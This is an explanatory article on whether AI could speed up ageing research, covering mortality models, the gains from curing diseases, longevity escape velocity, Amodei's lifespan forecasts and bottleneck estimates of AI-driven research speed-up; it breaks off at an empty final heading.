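# AI, Ageing Research and the Timing of Superintelligence

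## Ageing, superintelligence and the question of which comes first

Ageing is the gradual loss of bodily function over adult life, which steadily raises the risk of serious disease and death. Ageing research looks for ways to slow, stop or reverse that loss. Many people who think about artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently advanced system could do this research far faster than human scientists, and some cite the hope of curing disease and ageing as a main reason to build one soon. Others fear that such a system could kill everyone, and want it built later or never. A cure for ageing might come before very advanced AI, after it, or not at all, and how much people now alive gain or lose depends heavily on which happens.

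### Ageing as a rising hazard

Demographers measure ageing by the mortality hazard, the chance that a person alive at a given age will die within a year. In adults it rises exponentially with age. Ebeling, Rau and colleagues (2021), in *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same*, estimate that it rises by about 11% per year of age, doubling every six to seven years. *Hacking Aging* gives a doubling time of about eight years. Between ages 30 and 75, the hazard would increase about 110-fold at the first rate and about 50-fold at the second. New cases of cancer and stroke also become more common with age, at nearly the same rate as deaths, which is why *Hacking Aging* treats one underlying process as a plausible cause of both the new cases and the deaths.

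Death risk can also rise very slowly, stay flat for long periods or even fall with age, so this curve is not a law of nature. *The emerging role of miRNAs in biological aging and age-related diseases* gives the naked mole rat and the hydra, a small freshwater animal, as examples of long-lived species in which age-related disorders start late.

Treating a disease is different from treating ageing. A surgeon who removes a tumour takes away one likely cause of death but leaves the patient as old as before. Ebeling and colleagues tested whether disease speeds up ageing, using data on Swedes born between 1927 and 1930. They compared the risk of death at each age among people who had had a heart attack, diabetes or cancer with that of the whole population. If disease sped up ageing, the patients' risk should have risen more steeply with age, but they found no lasting difference in steepness. After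 a diagnosis by age 60, people with diabetes or a past heart attack had the risk of people roughly five to seven years older, and from there it rose at the ordinary rate. Cancer patients' risk jumped sharply and then drifted back towards everyone else's level, probably because the remaining patients had survived the cancer.

The natural reading is that disease moves a person onto a higher curve and a cure would move them back down, with the slope unchanged in both cases. The claim about cures is an inference, because the Swedish data cover people who fell ill, not people who were cured. Some of the groups were also small, such as the 320 women who had a heart attack at 60.

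Researchers who want to change the slope itself work from what they call the geroscience hypothesis. Espinoza (2025), in *Testing the Geroscience Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that acting on the cellular and molecular mechanisms of ageing can delay many age-related diseases together and so lengthen healthspan, the years of life spent free of serious disease. The main approaches are:

- drugs that slow ageing, such as rapamycin, which damps a signal that tells cells to grow;
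- removal of damaged cells, mainly "senescent" cells that have stopped dividing but stay in the tissue and inflame it;
- repair or replacement of worn tissue, with stem cells or with new organs;
- partial reprogramming, a brief use of the factors that turn adult cells into stem cells, meant to make cells younger without erasing their identity.

Clinical geroscience has a more modest goal than the word "cure" suggests. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice* separates the geroscience hypothesis from any search for indefinite lifespan and takes healthspan as the main outcome. In debates about AI, curing ageing usually means the much stronger goal of stopping the risk of death from rising with age, or even returning it to that of a young adult.

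Researchers also disagree about whether "ageing" is a single target. Blagosklonny (2013), in *Rapamycin extends life- and health span because it slows aging*, argues that mammals die of age-related diseases, which are the visible signs of ageing, rather than of ageing itself. *Open problems in ageing science*, a survey of the field's unanswered questions, lists the existence of fundamental ageing processes among the most studied. If such processes exist, a few treatments might hold back dozens of diseases; otherwise, "curing ageing" means curing the diseases one at a time, which would take far longer.

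### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Specialised or "narrow" AI does one kind of task, such as predicting which molecules will bind to a protein. Writers define these terms differently. The fullest treatment of when to build superintelligence is a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom does not define the terms exactly, and says that his argument does not depend on where the boundaries fall.

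The idea that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, and so does the link to medicine. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, medicine would make "giant strides every month", and the elimination of disease would leave the world overpopulated. He guessed the date as 1978. The book's editor added in brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor gave psychical research as an example, but people now raise much the same doubt about biology.

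Good set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant, and he was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

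*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. Good had not used the word in his argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took it from John von Neumann's remark that ever faster technical progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge tied the word to minds greater than human. He argued that once such minds drive research, they also build their successors, each on a shorter timescale, and human forecasts stop being useful. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The word now usually means a period in which AI improves AI, making technical progress far faster than before.

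Neither Good nor Vinge showed that medicine would advance as quickly as machine intelligence. Faster thinking helps where thinking is the bottleneck, but researchers studying ageing in mice must still wait about three years for the animals to grow old.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI will cure ageing mixes up three questions:

1. Does AI speed up biomedical research, and by how much?
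2. Does the prospect of AI make today's ageing research unnecessary?
3. Does the prospect of a cure change when superintelligence should be built?

Whether AI speeds up research has to be settled by evidence, not by enthusiasm for superintelligence. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and produce therapies that restore youth. But he thinks systems just short of AGI are unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

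The case for ageing research today also depends on when superintelligence arrives. A research programme that needs twenty years to reach patients will have added little if superintelligence arrives in ten and cures ageing soon afterwards. But if superintelligence takes forty years, or arrives and does harm, the same programme may be the only help most people now alive will get. Someone who is very optimistic about AI in medicine can therefore still want to fund ageing research as a hedge against being wrong about the timing.

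Biology alone can't settle when to build superintelligence, because the answer also depends on risk and values. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. If a successful superintelligence would have saved most of them, each year of delay means tens of millions of preventable deaths. But a year of delay may also allow safety research that lowers the chance of launching a superintelligence that kills everybody. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing within months of its arrival can therefore still think it should be delayed.

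### Four orders of events

A person can benefit from a cure only if they live to see it. The table below gives rough chances of that for two people, one now aged 30 and one now aged 75. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a life table. They assume an age-related hazard of 3% a year at age 75, the 11% slope that Ebeling and colleagues report, a further 0.07% a year at every age for causes such as accidents, and no medical progress in the meantime.

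| Years until a cure | Chance that the 30-year-old lives to see it | Chance that the 75-year-old lives to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
| 20 | 97% | 13% |
| 30 | 92% | under 1% |

The date hardly matters for the younger person within this range, but a delay from ten years to twenty removes most of the older person's hope.

Ordinary medical research might cure ageing before AGI arrives. Bostrom finds this more plausible if AGI is several decades away. By then the 75-year-old would almost certainly be dead, but the 30-year-old would have a good chance of benefiting. The 30-year-old could then expect a very long life even without superintelligence, and so would have more to lose from a bad launch and less to lose from waiting.

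Specialised AI might bring forward a cure for ageing, which could then arrive before AGI. *Artificial intelligence in life extension* identifies the most promising uses of narrow AI as finding combinations of drugs that slow ageing, detecting signs of biological age and fitting treatment to the patient. It suggests that these could carry people now living to longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Bostrom's doubts about trials and rollout count against this happening fast. They matter most for a 75-year-old, who needs the treatment within about a decade. A 75-year-old also needs more from it than a 30-year-old does, because a drug that only slows ageing would keep them near a biological age of 75.

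A third possibility is that AGI comes first and produces the cure. Bostrom's earlier essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed the "elimination of aging and disease" among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. The cure then depends on the launch going well. In a rich country, a 75-year-old can expect about 12 more years of life and a 30-year-old about 50 (round figures, for illustration). The older person would lose far fewer years in a fatal launch next year, but would probably die during a long wait for a safer one. On narrow self-interest, the old should therefore want superintelligence sooner than the young do, as Bostrom concludes.

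He adds that people also care about others, so a grandparent may prefer a slower schedule for a grandchild's sake. Beliefs about the danger can outweigh the effect of age. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says he is 58 and doubts he will reach 65, because he thinks AI may kill him first. He calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Finally, ageing might never be cured. The biology could prove too hard even with AI, in which case the two people would live out their remaining 12 and 50 years. Or a badly made superintelligence could kill them both, and the 30-year-old would lose about four times as many years as the other.

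The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. A developer might use AGI for medical research before releasing it more widely, so a cure could come after AGI exists but before its full effects. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing when AGI becomes available from when someone deploys it.

### Whose interests count

Two people can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about the timing of superintelligence because they differ on whose interests count. The person-affecting view, as writers on this topic use the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts possible future people whose existence depends on our choices.

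As an invented example, suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting fifty years would cut the chance to 1% but half the people alive today would die in the meantime. Suppose also that a successful launch would bring a cure for ageing, and that nothing else would. Of every 100 people now living, an average of 90 would receive the cure after an immediate launch and about 50 after a delayed one. Those who die during the wait would still live out their ordinary years, which a catastrophe would take from them. But if the cure is worth centuries of life, those years matter little by comparison, and launching now is better on the person-affecting view.

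On the impersonal view, waiting is better if the generations who could live in the future far outnumber the people alive today. Waiting raises the chance that humanity has a future at all from 90% to 99%, and under that condition the gain outweighs the deaths during the fifty-year wait.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's earlier book, already records that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, since advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die within the century. The impersonal view does not always favour delay either, because a long wait leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom's 2026 analysis, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, covers only the person-affecting side. When he posted it to an online forum, he warned that judging which timeline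 is best all things considered would require weighing other important factors.

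## How many years a cure for disease or for ageing would add

The steady climb of death risk through adult life has a simple formula, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz published in 1825:

hazard = A · exp(b · age)

Here A sets the overall level of the hazard and b sets how fast it rises with age. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b, so b is about 0.087 if the hazard doubles every eight years and about 0.104 if it rises by 11% a year, as Ebeling and colleagues found. The law describes adults from about age 30 and leaves out deaths that have little to do with age, such as most accidents.

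The hazard of death rises so steeply with age that even a large cut in death rates adds few years of life. Halving the hazard at every age would give a 30-year-old the remaining life expectancy of someone one doubling time younger, a gain of only about seven years.

### Curing cancer or heart disease

In *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) estimated that a cure for cancer would have prevented about 350,000 American deaths in its first year and cut the overall death rate by nearly 18%. But the survivors would have gone on ageing, and many would soon have died of heart disease or something else. Using the death rates of American men in 1964, Keyfitz calculated that ending all cancer would add 2.265 years to life expectancy at birth, a gain of 3%.

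The Gompertz law gives almost the same answer. Removing 18% of the hazard at every age has the same effect as making everyone ln(1/0.82)/b years younger, which is 2.3 years if the hazard doubles every eight years. This is an illustration, and the close match is partly luck, because cancer's share of deaths varies with age. The average gain would be unevenly distributed, with most people gaining nothing and those who would otherwise have died of cancer gaining something like a dozen years each.

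Keyfitz also derived a general measure of how much life expectancy responds to lower death rates. If l(a) is the share of people who survive to age a, then

H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da / ∫ l(a) da

and a 1% cut in death rates at all ages raises life expectancy at birth by about H percent. With the same hazard at every age, H would be 1. If everybody lived to exactly 75 and then died, H would be 0, because a slightly lower death rate would save nobody for long. For American men H fell from 0.33 in 1930 to 0.21 in 1964, and for women from 0.29 to 0.16. Keyfitz's explanation is that medicine had already dealt with the infections that killed people decades before anything else would have. The diseases that remained were crowded together in old age, so each new cure bought less time than the last.

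Curing cardiovascular disease would add more years of life than curing cancer. In Keyfitz's 1964 figures for men, a 1% drop in deaths from diseases of the heart, blood vessels and kidneys added nearly three times as much life as a 1% drop in cancer deaths. According to US government estimates based on 1989 life tables, eliminating all major cardiovascular disease would add 6.73 years and eliminating cancer would add 3.36. Curing both would add more than the sum of the two, because people saved from one could no longer die from the other soon afterwards.

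The same interaction explains why the value of a cancer cure has grown. Canudas-Romo found that Americans lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though cancer death rates had fallen. This is probably because death rates from other causes had fallen too, so a person saved from cancer had longer to live.

All these estimates treat causes of death as independent. Keyfitz thought this made them upper limits, since people who get cancer are probably more prone to other diseases. He added that if cancer and heart disease are just different effects of ageing in cells, the right target is ageing itself.

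### Slowing, stopping and reversing ageing

The table below compares disease cures with treatments that act on ageing as a whole. The figures are illustrative and rest on the same assumptions as the earlier table of waiting times.

| Change, starting now and lasting for life | Further years for a 30-year-old | Further years for a 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 12 |
| Age-related hazard cut by 18% (roughly, a cancer cure) | 52 | 13 |
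| Age-related hazard cut by half | 57 | 16 |
| Ageing at half speed | 87 | 16 |
| Ageing stopped at the present age | about 1,000 | 33 |
| Hazard returned to 0.07% a year and held there | about 1,400 | about 1,400 |

Halving the hazard would add about four years to the 75-year-old's life, and so would halving the speed of ageing. For the 30-year-old, slower ageing would add far more, because its effect compounds over decades. Stopping ageing would still leave the 75-year-old with a 3% chance of dying every year, so only reversing it would give old people a very long life.

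The last row follows Bostrom, who takes the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, about 0.05% to 0.08% a year, and asks how long people would live if it never rose. If the death rate is a constant m, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−mt) and the average survival time is 1/m. At 0.07% a year (m = 0.0007), the average is about 1,400 years.

The typical lifespan would be shorter than that average. With a constant hazard, about 7% of people would die within the first century, half would die within 990 years, and one in ten would live past 3,200. The average also varies greatly with the hazard chosen, from 1,250 years at 0.08% to 2,000 years at 0.05%, the two ends of Bostrom's range.

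Bostrom calls his 1,400-year figure conservative, because most deaths at age 20 come from external causes and a superintelligence could probably prevent many of them too. But the figure may be too high, because it assumes that the safety of a rich country at peace will last for more than a thousand years. If wars, pandemics or other disasters added 0.1 percentage points to everyone's annual risk of death, the average would fall to about 590 years. The figure is best read as an estimate for complete and permanent rejuvenation in a world that otherwise stays as safe as it is now for young adults in rich countries. Bostrom also considers a much weaker case, in which the underlying ageing processes remain and people gain only 20 years.

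### Longevity escape velocity

A person doesn't need a complete cure at the outset if treatments keep improving fast enough. At the ages when most people die, the death rate rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk of dying would stop rising as they aged. Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, called this rate of improvement "actuarial escape velocity". If medicine improves faster than this, remaining life expectancy rises as people get older.

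The next table shows how remaining life expectancy changes over time for someone who is 60 now, on the same illustrative assumptions. Each entry is based on that year's death rates. "Break-even progress" means that age-related death rates fall by 9.9% a year, which cancels the 11% rise with each year of age.

| Age reached | No progress | Break-even progress every year | Break-even progress for five years, then none |
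|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 61 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 62 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 65 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 70 | 15.3 | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 23.1 | 11.9 |

If break-even progress never stopped, the 60-year-old's risk of death would stay at about 0.7% a year, and they could expect to live some 140 more years. If it stopped after five years, they would from then on have the prospects of someone five years younger, so at 80 they would have those of a 75-year-old. Their risk at 65 would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from that year's figures whether progress would continue.

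The comparison with a rocket is misleading because a rocket that has reached escape velocity can switch off its engine and never fall back. Medicine has no such speed, since a fast gain this year does not guarantee another next year, and ageing resumes as soon as progress stops. De Grey chose the name "escape velocity", but his own image fits better. He described someone who has jumped off a cliff and is held up by jet propulsion only while the jet keeps firing.

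De Grey argues that progress would continue. A first generation of therapies that added 30% to healthy lifespan would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a second generation that added another 30%, and so on. His proposed therapies repair accumulated damage instead of slowing its build-up, and he thinks they could be improved to keep lengthening lives without new conceptual breakthroughs. He calculates that if death rates then fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

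The claim that life could be extended indefinitely is the weak point of de Grey's argument. People kept healthy to 120 or 130 may develop kinds of damage that nobody has seen before, and researchers can't study these until somebody lives long enough to have them. De Grey expects researchers to anticipate such problems further and further ahead, but in 2004 this prediction had no track record to support it. Keyfitz's figures for disease cures instead suggest smaller gains from each success, although they concern treatments that do not affect ageing.

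To reach the break-even threshold, death rates would have to fall roughly seven to fourteen times faster than they did in Western Europe in the 2010s. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, measured death rates in 450 regions there. Over that decade, the chance of dying between ages 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year. Between 55 and 74 it fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women.

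### Could lifespan double?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expects such AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling in a "compressed" twenty-first century on trend. He also notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live 200 years, which suggests to him that humans are not at a theoretical limit. A lifespan of 150 might be long enough for many people to reach escape velocity.

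He repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025, calling a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He concedes in the essay that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but says he is relying on the statistical trend anyway because smooth trends are usually made up of very different parts. He also notes that lifespan might double within the five to ten years without anyone being able to confirm it yet.

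The first problem is that a rise in life expectancy from 75 to 150 is on trend only if life expectancy grows by a constant percentage, and the historical record looks much more like a straight line. Going from 40 to 75 adds 35 years, while going from 75 to 150 adds 75. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) estimates that global life expectancy rose by a quarter of a year per year in the twentieth century. At that pace it would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 only in the middle of the twenty-fourth century. *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004) quotes the demographer James Vaupel, a leading optimist about the trend, as saying that the highest national figure could reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". So even if AI compressed a century of progress at the old pace into a decade, that would add about 25 years.

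The more serious problem is that past gains in life expectancy came largely from preventing early deaths. Life expectancy is an average, so preventing early deaths raises it even if nobody lives to a greater age than before. Suppose a quarter of babies die at birth and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy is then about 52. Saving all the babies raises it to 70, but still nobody lives past 70.

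Much of the twentieth-century rise was of this kind. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* points out that the gains from age 65 onwards were slow. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks the rise down by age for Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938. Their life expectancy rose by about half a year with each birth year. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer deaths before age 5, and only about a fifth from fewer deaths after 60. Child deaths are now so rare in rich countries that preventing the rest can't add another 35 years, let alone 75.

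In an illustrative calculation using the Gompertz law, adding 75 years through lower death rates alone, with ageing continuing at its normal speed, would require medicine to cut the age-related hazard at every age by a factor of several hundred to a few thousand, depending on how quickly that hazard doubles with age. Slowing ageing to about half its present speed from early adulthood would achieve most of the same gain. The next doubling of lifespan therefore depends on treating ageing, and the twentieth century provides very little evidence about how hard that is.

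Amodei's evidence from animals is more relevant, but weak. The turtles show that a vertebrate can live 200 years, but not that an adult human body can be changed to do so. De Grey, who is optimistic about extending human life, doubts that results in rodents carry over in proportion. He argues that drugs that mimic the effects of eating less would give long-lived species not much more than the same number of extra years as short-lived ones. Rats live only a few years, so a drug of this kind that extended their lives by 25–50% would add very little to a human life. Drugs that work in some other way might do better.

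### Slowing gains in the longest-lived populations

The best-known recent case against radical life extension is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the highest life expectancy. If medical advances were making life expectancy rise faster, the effect should have appeared in places like these.

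Instead, gains in life expectancy slowed. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of only six and a half years after 1990, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from Olshansky's university's UIC Today. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that life expectancy rose more slowly in every population in the most recent decade than in the 1990s, and that yearly gains fell below 0.2 years almost everywhere. Across all the populations, the team estimated that a recently born child has about a 5% chance of reaching 100 if a girl and 2% if a boy. More people were reaching old age, but maximum lifespan did not change, as the biologist William Mair notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

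Andrade and colleagues reached a similar result differently, by following people by year of birth in 23 rich countries and forecasting the rest of their lives with six methods. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains were 37% to 52% smaller, and no birth year reached an average lifespan of 100. Some of the methods had underestimated life expectancy for earlier generations, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. Much of the slowdown remained even when the researchers doubled the forecast pace of improvement. Over half of the slowdown came from ages under 5, where there were few deaths left to prevent. The findings support Olshansky's forecast, but they aren't evidence of a biological ceiling in old age.

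Bonnet and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt such a ceiling. Average gains in life expectancy across their 450 European regions roughly halved between the 1990s and 2018–2019, but the regions with the longest lives kept gaining fairly steadily, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. If people were running into a fixed limit, these leading regions should have slowed first. Instead, the slowdown was concentrated in regions that were already behind. It was closely tied to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which the researchers link partly to smoking, alcohol and poor diet. They add that many experts in the 1960s thought progress was exhausted, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease lengthened lives again. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis, demographers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, replied to Olshansky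 in the journal that published his paper, arguing that optimistic scenarios deserve consideration, according to the institute's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024).

These replies defend a continued rise of a year or two per decade, which is a long way from 150. Advocates of treating ageing object for a different reason. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* accepts that the old approach to age-related disease produced marginal results, but argues that those results are little guide to therapies aimed at the causes of ageing, which are not yet in widespread clinical use. According to The Independent, Olshansky thinks radical life extension is implausible this century *unless* biological ageing can be markedly slowed, and wants research to shift towards slowing it. His data are strong evidence against Amodei's appeal to the historical trend, but they can't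 show whether AI could help find treatments that break that trend.

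## How much faster AI could make biomedical research

Amodei bases his forecast of a 150-year lifespan on a broader claim that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. If he is right, researchers might develop treatments for ageing itself within about a decade of powerful AI arriving. If AI makes research only 1.5 times as fast, a century of progress would still take about 67 years.

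### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

The argument starts from what Amodei calls "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He pictures millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Many biologists expect such systems to be of limited use because they think AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they should think of AI as a researcher rather than a tool. His "virtual biologist" would do every part of a biologist's job, including designing experiments, running them with laboratory robots or telling people which ones to run, and inventing new ways of measuring things.

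He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Many are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks most other advances follow from these tools, so if AI produced the tools ten times as fast, the rest of biology and medicine would speed up too.

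Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend on skill more than on random search. Many came years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at the same time.

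These reasons make a speed-up plausible, but they don't establish its size. Repeated success could also come from better laboratories, students and funding. The CRISPR example was chosen in hindsight and leaves out the promising ideas that clever people pursued for 25 years without result. Amodei's figures of one discovery a year, half of all progress and a factor of ten are rough guesses.

He also sees limits on how much AI could speed up research. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months, and studies of people years or decades. Biological data are noisy and very incomplete, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These positions are consistent if each experiment has a minimum length and researchers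 need several rounds of experiments, but can run any number at once in each round.

Amodei thinks clinical trials could fit such a schedule if drugs worked better. Trials are slow, in his view, largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish, and he hopes that better cell and animal models will reduce the number of rounds of human testing. He considers such models especially important for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise take decades to test.

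### The bottleneck formula

A formula from computer science, called Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can shorten, s is the number of times faster that part becomes, and 1 − p is the share that takes as long as before. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody finds a way to skip one.

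In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a biomedical project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those tasks 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. The researchers would still have to wait for grants, for volunteers to enrol and for cells to grow.

The same formula can also produce Amodei's figure. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) supposes that 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is insights that must come one after another. The maximum speedup is then 1/0.1, or tenfold. Liang uses this to explain why Amodei's estimate is five to ten years rather than five to ten months.

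This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Liang assumes the 90% figure rather than measuring it. A tenfold speed-up also requires the routine work to take almost no time. If AI made the routine work ten times faster, research as a whole would go 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take 19 years.

Liang's model also relies on people for new insights, whereas Amodei's virtual biologist would have its own. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. Physical experiments, which the model leaves out, would then limit the speed of research. Liang notes that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years.

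### Estimates from biology and economics

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI could speed up biomedical projects. It collects 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or very large (above 10 times for laboratory work and above 50 times for thinking and writing). Based on these, the paper uses a speed-up of 2 times for current AI. For a very advanced future system, it uses 100 times for thinking and 25 times for laboratory work.

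They applied the factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for living things to grow or respond, and no factor can shorten that wait.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36 months | 31.5 months (1.1×) | 27.4 months (1.3×) |
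| Thinking 2 times faster | 24 months (1.5×) | 19.5 months (1.8×) | 15.4 months (2.3×) |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 months (3×) | 7.7 months (4.7×) | 3.6 months (10×) |

The tenfold speed-up in the bottom corner depends heavily on the three fixed months, which make up 83% of the sped-up project. Ageing research has much longer waits. If the project had to follow mice through three years of ageing instead of the three fixed months, it would take 69 months now and about 37 with the most advanced AI, a speed-up of only 1.9 times.

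The large speedups also come mostly from single tasks. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes each, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Gains on whole projects were much smaller. One AI-guided protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. The researchers who ran it thought continuous operation could cut this to a week or two, but they had not done so.

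Hebenstreit and colleagues then asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the future factors were plausible. Nearly all thought the factors were too high for forming hypotheses and for designing and carrying out experiments. About half accepted them for ethics approval and for writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample was small, and none of the researchers had used the kind of system they were judging.

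Estimates of p vary widely, partly because people count different things as thinking. Blekhman's 5% covers only reading and forming hypotheses. The eight researchers put 73% of their own projects' time under "cognitive" tasks, but that includes publication, one of the longest steps. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spent only about six hours on each round. AI could do those six hours of work in minutes, but peer review would get much shorter only if journals changed how they operate.

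*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model of a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much a weak step holds back the rest. Jones mostly assumes that bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law. An earlier study he co-wrote supports this assumption, since it found bottlenecks of about that strength in the median field among hundreds of scientific and technical fields.

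About a third of research spending now goes on things other than labour. If AI became infinitely good at half of the tasks this money pays for, progress would be 1.44 times as fast as it is now. If it became infinitely good at all of them, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to replace human work as well. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of human research tasks would make progress four times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast.

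A tenfold gain is therefore impossible in this model until AI takes over about half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If AI took over 60% of them, the machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now to reach that gain, and at 80% about ten times. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses", which he says will not deliver a tenfold gain if people must still do more than half of their present research tasks.

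In the case that produces the figure of 225, the remaining human tasks account for a fifteenth of the original budget, so the bottleneck formula alone would give a speed-up of 15. The model multiplies by 15 again because the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on those tasks. More money can buy more technicians and equipment, but it can't make a mouse age faster, so the figure does not mean that a given treatment would arrive 225 times sooner. Jones himself suggests that drug development may speed up only modestly even with superintelligence, because experiments make up so much of the work.

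He also gives a historical reason to take bottlenecks seriously. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. Drug development has a similar record. Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, points out that the industry adopted genetically engineered proteins, genomics and rapid automated screening without obviously becoming more productive overall. Amodei could fairly reply that each of these innovations sped up a few tasks, while the system he describes would do nearly all of them.

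A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold rate for the whole decade, and even if research started at that rate, it might not last. Jones notes that if discoveries get harder as a field advances, a burst of AI progress will have a larger effect at first than later on. The evidence he cites from economic growth and computer chips suggests that discoveries do get harder.

### Latency and throughput

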